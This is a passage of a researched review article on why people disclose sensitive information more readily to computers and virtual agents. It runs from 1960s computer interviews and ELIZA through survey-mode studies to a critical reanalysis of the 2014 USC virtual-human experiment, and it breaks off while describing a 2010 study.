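# Why people disclose more readily to conversational virtual agents: fear of self-disclosure, rapport and social support

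## What is self-disclosure, and why do people hold back?

Self-disclosure means sharing personal information about oneself. People disclose to friends, partners and doctors, and since the 1960s researchers have also studied what people disclose to computers. People sometimes tell a machine things they would keep from another person. Psychologists and computer scientists have offered two main reasons for this. How much good such conversations do is still debated.

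A patient who drinks about thirty glasses of wine a week may tell his doctor that he drinks fifteen. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, repeat the saying that clinicians should double the drinking that patients report and halve the exercise. Stronger evidence comes from a study described by Rastegar, Kunins and colleagues (2013) in *2012 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*. In it, 6,861 outpatients of the US veterans' health service answered the same three questions about alcohol twice, once at the clinic and once by post within 90 days. The answers pointed to unhealthy drinking in 390 people at the clinic and 765 by post, and 61% of those 765 had given clinic answers that didn't indicate a problem. Hurried questioning by staff may account for part of the gap, and some people's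 drinking will have changed in three months, though hardly enough to double the count.

A blood test can check such answers, because alcohol leaves a marker called phosphatidylethanol. *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease* reviews a study of 279 American patients with chronic liver disease, 58% of whom reported drinking less than their blood indicated. Some of them may have been mistaken. The Swedish doctors interviewed for *B-phosphatidylethanol testing to identify hazardous alcohol use in primary health care* rarely suspected dishonesty, and sometimes thought the gap arose because patients believed they drank as much as everyone else. A less judgmental listener can help patients disclose only what they know and are holding back.

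### Breadth and depth

The standard terms for describing self-disclosure come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. They argued that two people grow close by telling each other more, in both breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of topics. An early questionnaire, which Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) still use as a starting point in *Personally speaking*, sorted topics into six groups: opinions, tastes, work or studies, money, personality and the body. Depth is how intimate the information is. Colleagues may talk about many topics without telling each other anything intimate.

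*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides the depth of self-disclosure into four levels. The invented remarks below are all about alcohol, to show that depth depends much more on how personal and sensitive a remark is than on its topic.

| Level | What it covers | Invented remark |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Facts that cost nothing to share | "I'm going to the bar on the corner with my team on Friday." |
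| Preference | Tastes, habits, daily routine | "I like red wine better than beer, usually with dinner." |
| Personal meaning | Experiences and relationships that matter to the speaker | "Sunday drinks with my father were how we finally became close." |
| Emotional vulnerability | Feelings and facts that expose the speaker | "I hide the bottles before my wife gets home, and I'm scared I can't stop." |

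The boundaries between levels of self-disclosure are not always clear. Kwok and colleagues had one language model write remarks at a prescribed depth and another check that depth. The second model confirmed the intended level for every remark about preferences and every vulnerable remark, but for only 76% of those meant to carry personal meaning.

Social penetration theory also holds that disclosure deepens gradually as two people take turns. One person confides something, the other confides something equally intimate, and both go a little further. A student quoted in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had typed fears and insecurities into ChatGPT that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend", although the theory would suggest that a machine makes a poor confidant because it has no secrets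 to share in return. People also confide a good deal in strangers on trains, because they do not expect to meet them again.

### What telling brings, and what it can cost

Disclosure can bring relief. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots* cites a meta-analysis of 146 randomized studies, which found that people who disclosed their thoughts gained in well-being. Disclosure can also bring people closer, as social penetration theory predicts, and it can help them get help, since a doctor or friend can do little about a problem that nobody has mentioned.

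Patients often say they withhold information from clinicians to avoid judgment or embarrassment. Levy and colleagues surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples, one limited to people aged 50 and over. They asked about seven kinds of information, such as an unhealthy diet or disagreement with the doctor's advice, but did not ask about alcohol. In the general sample, 81% had withheld at least one kind from a clinician at some time, as had 61% of the older sample. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which respondents chose for 82% of the things they had withheld in the general sample and 64% in the older one. They chose embarrassment for 61% and 50%. For about a third of the things withheld, they did not want the information in their medical record, and for about one in eight they worried that the clinician would tell their family. Respondents picked these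 reasons from a list, sometimes years later, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some may be after-the-fact explanations.

Three different worries are mixed together in that list, and a machine need not affect them equally.

*Fear of self-disclosure* is the worry, while speaking, that the listener will think badly of what one reveals. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, distinguish it from *impression management*, which is shaping what one says to be seen favourably. Because one is a feeling and the other a behaviour, they can occur separately. A frightened patient may still tell the whole truth, while a calm job applicant may polish every answer. One patient at an HIV clinic, quoted in *A qualitative study examining the benefits and challenges of incorporating patient-reported outcome*, kept quiet mainly to spare the clinician: "I'll feel bad to tell her that I'm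 drinking". When many people adjust their answers to look good, the resulting distortion in the data is called social desirability bias.

*Concern about where the data go* has little to do with the listener's opinion. Health workers and others consulted for *Information standards for recording alcohol use in electronic health records* pointed out that a note about alcohol misuse can affect life insurance, a driving licence or a job. The concern is sharper for soldiers. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, explain that US service members complete an official health questionnaire after a deployment, that the answers enter their military record, and that many expect to lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit a psychiatric symptom. A kinder interviewer doesn't remove this concern, and a machine may make it worse because it can keep a transcript.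 Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that could identify them, which is roughly what we would expect if they worried less about the chatbot than about who might read the file.

Whether people disclose can depend more on how badly they need something than on fear of judgment. Vissoci, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with reporting behaviour of alcohol use in Moshi, Tanzania*, interviewed 246 injured patients who drank. Only 26 had ever talked to a health professional about their drinking. Those 26 perceived about as much stigma around drinking as the rest, but they drank more and had suffered more harm from it. With so few disclosers, the study could easily have missed a real effect of stigma, and whether a patient has ever discussed alcohol also depends on whether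 anyone asked.

### Rapport, agents and hidden operators

Clinicians have long built rapport to help reticent people open up. Rapport is the feeling of harmony, mutual attention and ease between two parties in a conversation. Good listeners create it with nods, eye contact and well-chosen follow-up questions, and engineers have tried to build software that does the same.

A conversational agent is software that converses in text or speech. A chatbot is a conversational agent that uses text. A virtual human is a conversational agent with an animated human body that speaks, listens and gestures on a screen.

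Many experiments with such agents use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates an agent that participants may take to be automatic. In a typical example by Ferland and colleagues, participants talked to "Joanna", a scheduling assistant whose only visible parts were a small circuit board and a loudspeaker. A researcher in another room chose Joanna's lines from a fixed set. Joanna asked about the day's appointments and how stressful they would be, but offered no opinions and revealed nothing about itself. Even so, 28 of the 33 participants made at least one remark that the researchers marked as a possible self-disclosure, with 256 such remarks over 114 sessions.

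The method lets researchers try out an agent before the software is good enough to run it. It also lets them separate what participants believe about the agent from what is true. Researchers tell participants either that a program runs the agent (a computer frame) or that a person does (a human frame), and either statement may be false.

### What researchers measure

"People disclose more to machines" can mean several things, depending on what a researcher counted.

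The easiest measure to collect is stated willingness. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* gave participants a scenario and compared how willing they were to reveal sensitive health information to a medical chatbot or a human provider. This measures what people expect they would do, and they are often wrong. Reported fear is closer to actual behavior because participants have a real conversation, then fill in a questionnaire about how worried they felt. Gratch and colleagues relied on such reports and acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how much anyone disclosed.

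Other measures use the conversation itself. Words are easy to count, but a talkative person may disclose little. Among Ferland and colleagues' participants, the correlation between words spoken and number of disclosures was 0.45, so word count accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in disclosure. Intimacy ratings are a more direct measure. Human judges or, more recently, language models read the transcript and score how personal each remark is. These ratings have the same problem in the middle of the scale that Kwok and colleagues found.

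Last, researchers can count admitted symptoms. Lucas and colleagues used three yes-or-no questions from the military questionnaire, about nightmares or unwanted memories, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. These admissions matter because a "yes" can lead to treatment. Researchers usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty. This is reasonable when the symptom carries a stigma, but they can't check it without something like the blood test for alcohol.

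A result on one of these measures may not hold for another. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites one experiment in which people shared more information with a human than with a humanoid robot, and another in which people felt less tense with a robot than with a human. These findings are compatible, because someone can feel more relaxed with a robot and still tell it less.

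To compare results across different scales, researchers often convert them to an effect size called d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. Suppose that people who think a person is listening average 20 points on a fear questionnaire, that people who think a program is listening average 18, and that the standard deviation in each group is 4. Then

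d = (20 − 18) / 4 = 0.5.

With a standard deviation of 10, the same two points would give a d of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' scores overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who believes the listener is human will be the more fearful about 64% of the time when d is 0.5 and about 56% of the time when it is 0.2, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Small experiments also estimate d imprecisely. With thirty people in each group, a measured d of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to about 1.

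### Two explanations

One explanation for disclosure to machines is that a program will not judge people, gossip about them or treat them differently later. If so, disclosure depends on who the speaker believes is listening. Gratch and colleagues divide the human audience into two parts that an experimenter can remove separately: "mere presence", another person in the room, and "mere belief", the thought that a person somewhere is observing one's answers. This explanation implies that an agent does not need charm. A plain form on a screen should work as well as a virtual human, and perhaps better, since a face might bring back the sense of being watched.

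The rival explanation is that rapport leads people to open up to a listener who seems attentive. A well-designed agent can seem attentive consistently because it doesn't get tired or impatient. If so, anonymity alone is not enough, and people should disclose less on an anonymous form than to an agent that nods at the right moments.

Rapport and freedom from disapproval can both encourage disclosure, and Lucas and colleagues hope that they do. The two tend to conflict with a human interviewer, because the person who builds the rapport can also disapprove. A virtual human might offer rapport without disapproval, but this depends on how people respond to attention that they believe comes from a program. A patient who is sure that nobody is there has no disapproval to fear, but may also have less reason to care when the virtual human nods.

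## Did people tell computers more before computers could hold a conversation?

From the 1960s to the 1990s, patients and survey respondents generally told computers more than they told human interviewers, especially about things that embarrassed them. The first computers that interviewed patients had no face or voice, and patients could reply only by pressing keys, so there was little rapport. People therefore do not need an attentive listener to disclose things to a machine. It is harder to say why they told computers more, because the computers differed from human interviewers in several ways at once.

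### Interviews by keyboard

In 1965 Warner Slack, a young neurologist at the University of Wisconsin, programmed a small laboratory computer called the LINC to take allergy histories. Questions appeared on a screen, the patient pressed one of four keys, and each answer determined the next question. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) compared the computer's histories of 50 patients with those that physicians had recorded. The computer's histories were better on the patients' past history but less detailed on their current asthma. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because few people are ashamed of allergy symptoms, and a program that never skips a question will collect more facts than a hurried doctor even if patients are equally frank with both.

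The first patient to try the program was an older man recovering from a heart attack. He laughed at some of the text and talked back to the machine, sometimes praising it and sometimes criticizing it. In *Cyber medicine*, Slack (1998) was sure that the man would never have said such things to a doctor face to face. But Slack, himself a doctor, was in the room watching, and people were walking in and out behind a thin partition where another team was running an experiment. The man presumably spoke freely despite their presence because he was talking to the machine rather than to the doctor.

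The claim about embarrassment dates from 1968, when Slack and his colleague Lawrence Van Cura published a paper on patients' reactions to these interviews. Slack (2018) wrote in *Cybermedicine* that patients often said they found it easier to tell the computer about potentially embarrassing matters than to tell their doctor. The patients were comparing from memory and speaking to the people who had built the program, and they described how easy disclosure felt, not how much they disclosed. When the researchers asked patients to compare the computer with doctors, the answers were mixed. Some patients said they preferred the computer and also said they preferred the doctor, and Slack, in *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, suspected that they did not want to hurt anyone's feelings.

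Later studies compared what patients reported to computers with what they reported in other ways. Slack's review describes patients in treatment for alcoholism who found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist, and others who were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, being fired or a suicide attempt. Potential blood donors also reported more HIV risk factors in a computer interview than in the Red Cross's usual questionnaire and interview. Slack acknowledges exceptions, including a 1983 comparison of computer, face-to-face and written questions about alcohol, drugs and tobacco.

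In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues, also at Wisconsin, described a computer interview for suicidal patients. The 22 patients who took it preferred it to talking to a physician. According to Time's *A computer may know*, the team also compared the program's predictions with those of therapists in 72 cases, and the program's success rested on three patients whom it correctly identified. Even a larger success would have been poor evidence about disclosure, because the program fed the answers into a mathematical model, which can predict better than a therapist even if patients disclose nothing extra. Greist, Klein and colleagues (1983) observe in *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* that mathematical predictions had almost always beaten clinical ones.

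These early programs were not entirely neutral, either. *Computer Applications in Psychiatry* (Spitzer and Endicott, 1975) describes one that Slack and the psychiatrist Maxie Maultsby wrote to take psychiatric histories in the manner of a cheerful interviewer. When a patient answered "no" to a question about something bad, the screen might show "Gee, I am glad to hear that." This rewards patients for denying a problem, which is the opposite of what a clinician would want. Some patients admitted serious problems anyway. One printed summary lists three suicide gestures and a history of self-inflicted injury.

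Patients who feel less embarrassed with a computer may still prefer a clinician. *Computerized and clinician assessment of depression and anxiety* (1994) compared reactions to computer and clinician interviews among 180 psychiatric outpatients and 76 adults without a psychiatric disorder. Participants felt less embarrassed giving information to the computer, but they rated clinicians as more sensitive to their needs and better at finding out how they really felt. The psychiatric patients preferred the clinician.

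### ELIZA

A patient who answers with four keys can disclose only what the programmer thought to ask about. Slack later wrote a computer health interview for the staff of a Boston hospital. More than 3,200 employees took it, and about half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than the questions covered.

ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, let people type whatever they liked. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that word, usually one that reworded the sentence as a reply. If someone typed "I am worried about my son", a rule could drop the first two words, change "my" to "your" and produce "How long have you been worried about your son?" When no keyword matched, ELIZA used a stock phrase, such as a request to go on. Weizenbaum modeled the replies on the nondirective psychotherapy of Carl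 Rogers, in which the therapist largely reflects the client's own statements. Spitzer and Endicott explain that he chose this style because its range of responses is fairly narrow, and he wanted to study language rather than treat anyone.

People confided in ELIZA all the same, and this disturbed Weizenbaum. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested saving everyone's conversations to examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He knew the program understood nothing, and he was alarmed that brief contact with it could lead sensible people to treat it as if it did. He was also dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginnings of automated therapy.

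Weizenbaum took these incidents as signs that people were responding to the program as they would to a person, which would favor rapport as the explanation. Fear of disclosing things to other people explains them at least as well. His secretary wanted another person out of the room and the other users did not want anyone to read what they had typed, but none of them seems to have worried about telling ELIZA.

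Not everyone liked talking to a computer. Spitzer and Endicott reproduce a conversation with a similar program, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's group wrote to provide therapy. The user called it a stupid machine, complained that it had no feelings and could not experience what a person experiences, and concluded that they were not communicating. This user had no reason to fear the program's disapproval, but did not value its attention either.

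### An illusion of privacy

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 100 measures of disclosure from 39 studies dated 1969 to 1994. Overall, people disclosed more when a computer administered the questions than when they faced an interviewer or filled in a paper form.

Weisband and Kiesler found that computers had a larger advantage over face-to-face interviews than over other methods, which makes sense if much of the benefit comes from removing the interviewer. The advantage was also larger for sensitive information, as one would expect if computers work by reducing fear, since people have little reason to fear questions about topics such as food preferences. It was also larger for medical and psychiatric patients, who may have had more to hide.

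The advantage was also smaller in the more recent studies, but still present. If people disclosed more to computers only because no interviewer was present, the advantage should not have shrunk, since computer forms had no interviewer in either 1969 or 1994. Weisband and Kiesler attribute the decline partly to changes in computer interfaces. People may also have learned more about what computers do with information.

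Their explanation is consistent with this. They argued that a computer form gives people a feeling of safety from criticism and "an illusion of privacy", as if their answers disappeared into the machine. In fact, a computer can keep an answer longer than a doctor can remember it, and can easily copy it. If the advantage depends on people overlooking this, it should shrink as they become more aware of it. Some early programs did offer real privacy. Greist and colleagues mention interviews that let patients decide afterward how their answers could be used, or delete the whole interview.

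### What happens when the interviewer stays but cannot hear

Survey researchers had a practical interest in these questions because the AIDS epidemic had made accurate figures on sex and drug use urgently necessary. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, tested three methods on more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. In the first, an interviewer read the questions aloud and typed the answers into a computer. In the second, respondents read the questions on the screen and typed the answers themselves. The third was the same as the second, except that respondents also heard the questions through headphones, which helps people who read poorly.

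Tourangeau and Smith could look for signs of misreporting without a blood test or similar check. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have sex only with each other. Every new pairing adds one partner to the men's total and one to the women's, so the two averages must be equal. In surveys, men usually report considerably more partners than women, so somebody is misreporting. In this experiment, the gap between men and women narrowed when respondents entered their own answers. More of them also admitted to using illegal drugs, particularly when they wore the headphones.

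The result on partners also shows that a lower count can be the more honest answer, since a man who stops boasting will report fewer partners.

Every group in this experiment answered questions from a computer, so the computer itself cannot explain the difference. The groups differed in whether respondents had to tell another person their answers. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (Oates, Crichton and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Tourangeau and Smith as concluding that the presence of an interviewer mattered and computerization hardly did. "Presence" is slightly misleading, because in surveys of this kind the interviewer normally brings the computer, explains how to use it and stays nearby in case of trouble, but no longer learns the answers as respondents give them.

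A larger experiment suggests that the computer can matter too. In the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males in the United States, Lindberg, Pleck, Sonenstein, Charles Turner and others randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to answer either on a computer with headphones or on a paper questionnaire. Neither group had to answer aloud to an interviewer, but estimates of sex between males, of injecting drugs and of sex with people who injected drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group.

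One possible reason is that a paper answer stays visible until someone collects it, while an answer on a screen disappears when the next question comes up. The headphones may also have helped poor readers, who can misunderstand or skip a written question. Error could also have inflated the estimates, because these behaviors are rare. If only one boy in a hundred has injected drugs, another two in a hundred who press the wrong key, by mistake or as a joke, will triple the estimate. Error seems unlikely to explain everything, since reports of several other risk behaviors also rose, but a threefold difference in a rare behavior is weaker evidence than it appears.

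### Did the advantage last?

Once people began using computers to talk to each other, researchers could hide the listener from view while keeping the listener human. In experiments Adam Joinson published in 2001, pairs of people revealed more about themselves when they typed to each other than when they talked face to face. Pairs who typed also revealed more when they could not see each other than when they were connected by video. According to Oates and colleagues, the general conclusion is that people who feel less identifiable reveal more and worry less about looking good. They also cite a study of personal blogs in which more anonymous bloggers disclosed less.

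Joinson's result has not held as a general rule. *Reflecting on Connecting*, a later meta-analysis of studies comparing computer-mediated with face-to-face communication, found more self-disclosure face to face. The difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether the study was an experiment or a survey, and whether people communicated by text or video. An earlier review that Oates and colleagues discuss had found studies reporting more, equal and less disclosure online.

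This is consistent with Weisband and Kiesler because they studied forms, while the later reviews studied conversations between people. A person who types to another person still has someone to impress. Both results make sense if people disclose more when no human is listening, but a screen between two people does little by itself.

In 2019, Oates and colleagues compared ways of interviewing people about sensitive topics. For an earlier study of people who bought sensitive items online, such as illegal drugs or sex aids, two of them had put great effort into a secure, anonymous chat system. Many participants gave their names or personal email addresses anyway, and a few had trouble using the system. For the comparison, the researchers randomly assigned participants to seven conditions and collected 154 interviews. Five of the conditions were video, audio, email, chat and a written survey.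 The other two were the survey without an appointment and a version of the chat designed to make participants feel identifiable.

The researchers noticed some qualitative differences in rapport, disclosure and anonymity, but found little evidence that the interview mode changed the experience or the data. The clearest differences were practical, as audio and video interviews cost more and lost more participants.

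The study is good evidence against a large difference between one way of reaching a human interviewer and another, but it does not show that the medium never matters. Each of the seven conditions had about 22 interviews, and with groups of that size a standard statistical test would miss a true effect of d = 0.5 nearly two times out of three. The study also had no condition in which participants sat across from an interviewer. A human conducted all the interviews proper, whereas the early studies were about not having a human interviewer.

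### What a computer form removes

Gratch and colleagues distinguish the mere presence of another person from the mere belief that someone is observing one's answers as one gives them, which helps to sort these results. The two usually occur together, but Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique that separates them. The interviewer asks the question, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when they have to tell the interviewer, even though the interviewer is still there and they know that someone will eventually read the answer.

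Rapport is the third thing that can change. The table shows how the methods in this section compare.

| Method | Another person in the room | Someone learns each answer at once | Room for rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview with sealed answers | Yes | No | Some |
| Computer questions with an interviewer nearby | Yes | No | Little |
| Typed chat with a person elsewhere | No | Yes | Some |
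| Paper form filled in alone | No | No | None |
| Computer form filled in alone | No | No | None |

A study that compares the first method with the last changes all three columns. If people disclose more on the computer form, the reason may be the empty room, the absence of an observer, or both. The form also lacks rapport, and nobody knows whether that increases or reduces disclosure. Gratch and colleagues argue that a weaker sense of connection reduces it, in which case people disclosed more on computer forms despite the lack of rapport, and would disclose still more to a warmer machine. But Oates and colleagues point out that strong rapport can also lead people to say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, in which case the lack of rapport may have been part of the computer form's advantage.

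The sealed envelope and the Cook County experiment suggest that belief alone matters, because in both cases an interviewer could stay in the room without learning the answers. But neither isolates the effect of belief, because respondents who write or type an answer also avoid saying it aloud, and ticking a box about an abortion may be easier than saying the word, whoever is listening. The survey of adolescent males raises a different problem, because the last two rows of the table are identical. If the two groups did differ in honesty, something not in the table must have mattered, such as what respondents thought would happen to their answers afterward.

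To isolate the effect of belief on disclosure, a study would need to give everyone the same questions, the same way of answering and the same on-screen interviewer, with nobody else in the room. It would vary only what participants were told about who was listening.

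## Does believing that no human is listening reduce the fear of disclosing?

Believing that no human is listening probably reduces the fear of disclosing, but by less than the best-known experiment reports. In 2014, Gratch and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk to a virtual human, telling some that a program controlled it and others that a person did. People who believed a program was in control reported less fear of being judged. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether this belief also leads people to disclose more.

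### The 2014 experiment

The researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads website Craigslist. Each participant talked to a virtual human called Ellie, with nobody else in the room. The conversation resembled an intake interview at a clinic. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where participants came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended by asking what they were most proud of. Ellie also nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that."

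Before the interview, an experimenter promised participants anonymity and described the system in one of two ways, chosen at random. In the computer frame, participants heard that the virtual human used artificial intelligence, with speech recognition to work out what they were saying and "a complex series of equations" to choose the best response. In the human frame, participants heard that the virtual human was "like a puppet". The experimenter's colleague would see and hear them on a screen in another room and choose its questions and responses from a set of recordings.

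Under each description of the virtual human, a program controlled it for some participants and a hidden person controlled it for the others. The operators were not supposed to know which description a participant had heard.

To measure fear, the researchers adapted a standard questionnaire on fear of negative evaluation, which measures how much people generally worry about what others think of them. They reworded it to ask about the interview that had just ended, for example whether participants had been afraid that the interviewer was noticing their shortcomings. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers added up the ratings.

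The measure of impression management was less direct. It used claims that are too good to be true of most people, such as never regretting a decision. Someone who agrees with many of them is probably trying to look good. A related scale measured self-deception, meaning a sincere but overly favorable view of oneself. Participants also rated how easy the system was to use.

| Average score | Told it was a program | Told it was a person | Really a program | Really a person |
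|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | 66.29 | 69.03 |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who thought they were talking to a program were less afraid of disclosing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). They also did less impression management, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05). The difference in self-deception was not significant. Gratch and colleagues had expected this, because anonymity should make people more honest with others but not necessarily with themselves.

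Whether a program or a human operator actually controlled the virtual human made no significant difference to participants' fear of self-disclosure or impression management. Participants found the automated version harder to use because it made more mistakes. The estimate is rough, however, and the data do not rule out a two-point difference in fear between the program and the operator, which is about as large as the effect of what participants were told about who was in control.

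### How large was the difference in fear?

Gratch and colleagues give the effect on fear as d = 0.75, which would be fairly large. Their other figures imply about half that. They report F(1, 130) = 4.90, where F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and 130 reflects the number of people in the analysis. For two groups of about the same size,

d ≈ 2 × √(F / 130) = 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39.

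Calculating d from the averages gives the same answer. The groups differed by 2.07 points, and the standard errors printed beside the averages imply a standard deviation of about 5.4 within each group, so d is about 2.07 / 5.4, or 0.38. The same formula reproduces the two effect sizes that Gratch and colleagues give for ease of use, 0.30 and 0.52. The 0.75 is therefore almost certainly a mistake.

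If d is 0.39, a randomly chosen person from the human frame would be more fearful than one from the computer frame about 61% of the time, compared with 70% if d were 0.75. But 0.39 is an estimate from about 67 people in each group, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7.

Neither group was very afraid. If the researchers kept all eight fear items from the standard questionnaire, the average rating per item was about 2.1 in the computer frame and 2.3 in the human frame, so both groups mostly disagreed that they had been afraid. There was therefore little fear to reduce, although patients with more to hide might be more afraid.

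### The people who did not believe it

Many participants are missing from these results. The researchers excluded 21 sessions because the hidden operator had learned which description the participant had heard. They also asked participants afterward who had controlled the virtual human, and excluded everyone whose answer did not match the description. That left 154 people, which implies that about 64 failed the question, or nearly three in ten of those asked. The automated system failed in nine more sessions, and eleven people did not complete the fear questionnaire.

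Excluding people who did not believe the description can undo the benefit of random assignment, although it makes sense if the aim is to study belief. Suppose that some people tend to suspect they are being watched and are also more afraid of being judged. They would believe the experimenter in the human frame and stay in the analysis, but in the computer frame they would suspect a hidden observer and be excluded. The remaining human-frame group would then be more fearful than the remaining computer-frame group, even if the description had no effect on anyone. Because 77 people remained in each frame, one description was probably not much harder to believe than the other, but different kinds of people may have doubted each one. Analyzing everyone by the description they heard would have avoided this problem.

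The questions about fear are also hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the interviewer is a program may say they weren't afraid it noticed their shortcomings simply because they don't think programs notice shortcomings. Their answer need not mean they felt calmer. The impression management scale avoids this problem because its statements don't mention the interviewer. But it is a questionnaire people answered after the interview, so it is only indirect evidence of what they did during it.

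The human frame also differed from an ordinary conversation with a person. People who talk to a doctor can see who is listening, but these participants were told that a stranger would watch them from another room and speak through the virtual agent. One of them called it weird to have people "in the other room listening in" and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The results may therefore reflect discomfort with a hidden observer and exaggerate how uncomfortable people would be with an ordinary interviewer.

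### Sadness and willingness to disclose

The team published a fuller account the same year in *Computers in Human Behavior*, with Gale Lucas as lead author. It adds two measures that do not depend on what participants said about themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an analysis of the video found that people's faces showed more intense sadness when they believed no human was watching. An observer also rated people in the computer frame as more willing to disclose, based on their responses to sensitive questions such as how close they were to their family.

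*Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that Ellie also asked participants what they felt guilty about and which event they would like to erase from their memory. People have good reason to hold back when answering such questions, so these questions test disclosure better than questions about hobbies.

The observer's ratings are the more important of the two new results because they concern disclosure itself. However, they measure how willing someone seemed to disclose rather than how much the person revealed. A sad face could also have influenced the ratings, so the two results may not be independent.

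### No human interviewer took part

Everyone in the experiment talked to the same virtual human, so the experiment cannot show that people disclose more to a virtual human than to a person. New Statesman (2014) described the comparison correctly, but others did not. Abrams, writing for USC, reported that patients were more willing to disclose personal information to virtual humans than to actual ones. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies, in *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), also compared the virtual human with "an actual human health professional".

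Studies that did include a human interviewer have had different results. At the same institute, Faust and Artstein found in *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* that people talked substantially less to a virtual character than to a human interviewer, and filled twice as many pauses with sounds such as "um".

Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, had 55 Japanese students take two mental health interviews, one with a virtual agent and one with a clinical psychologist. The students reported more symptoms overall to the psychologist but more sex-related symptoms to the agent. The overall result is hard to interpret because the psychologist's interview was longer and covered the students' whole lives, while the agent asked mainly about current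 symptoms. The result about sex is more striking because the agent's interview was shorter, unless its questions covered sex more directly.

### Three theories

Psychologists have proposed several theories of how people respond to a listener they believe is a machine, and these theories predict different results for the 2014 experiment.

The simplest explanation is evaluation apprehension, the tension people feel when someone may be judging them. *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Crystal Hoyt and colleagues in which people attempted an unfamiliar task in front of two virtual figures. They did worse if they believed that people controlled the figures, but about as well as they did alone if they believed that a program did. By the same logic, people in the computer frame should be less afraid of disclosing, and they were.

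The theory of computers as social actors predicts that telling people whether a human or a computer is listening will make no difference. Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people automatically respond socially to anything that talks, interacts or fills a human role, because human brains evolved when only humans did these things. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did, as if they were being polite to it. They denied that they would ever treat a computer that way.

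If people are polite to a plain computer, they may also want to impress a virtual human with a face and voice. In another experiment, people who interacted with a talking face on a screen presented themselves in a better light than those who interacted with text. Gratch and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2013 dissertation. The wish to look good increasingly distorted the answers of patients who repeatedly used a virtual human, while this distortion fell among patients who used a text system. The benefit of believing that no human is listening could therefore wear off with repeated use, which the USC experiment could not test because it lasted only one session.

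In the third theory, the threshold model of social influence, Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed that a virtual figure influences people once it seems human enough. When people believe another person controls the figure, it passes this threshold easily, even if it behaves stiffly. It has to behave very realistically to pass when they believe a program controls it.

| Theory | Effect of believing it is a program | Effect of more lifelike behavior |
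|---|---|---|
| Evaluation apprehension | Less fear | Little, if people are sure it is a program |
| Computers as social actors | None | More concern about looking good |
| Threshold model | Less fear, unless it is very lifelike | More concern, mainly if people believe it is a program |

The 2014 result is evidence against the strict version of computers as social actors, but it does not help to choose between the other two theories. The threshold model fits either outcome, because if the description had made no difference, its supporters could have replied that Ellie was lifelike enough to pass the threshold. Testing the model requires varying both how lifelike the agent is and what people believe about it.

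A listener can make people hide things, but can also encourage them to give fuller answers, as most people do when someone seems interested. None of the three theories predicts which effect will be stronger.

### Other tests of the label

von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, had already run an experiment that varied both things. Gratch was one of the researchers, and they also recruited people in Los Angeles through Craigslist. All 83 participants talked to the same virtual woman. She asked about their most special experience of the previous day, which of their characteristics they were most proud of, and the biggest disappointment of their life. Half of the participants heard that she was a program, while the other half heard that she copied the movements of another participant in a different room. For some people in each group she nodded as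 they spoke, and for the rest she did not.

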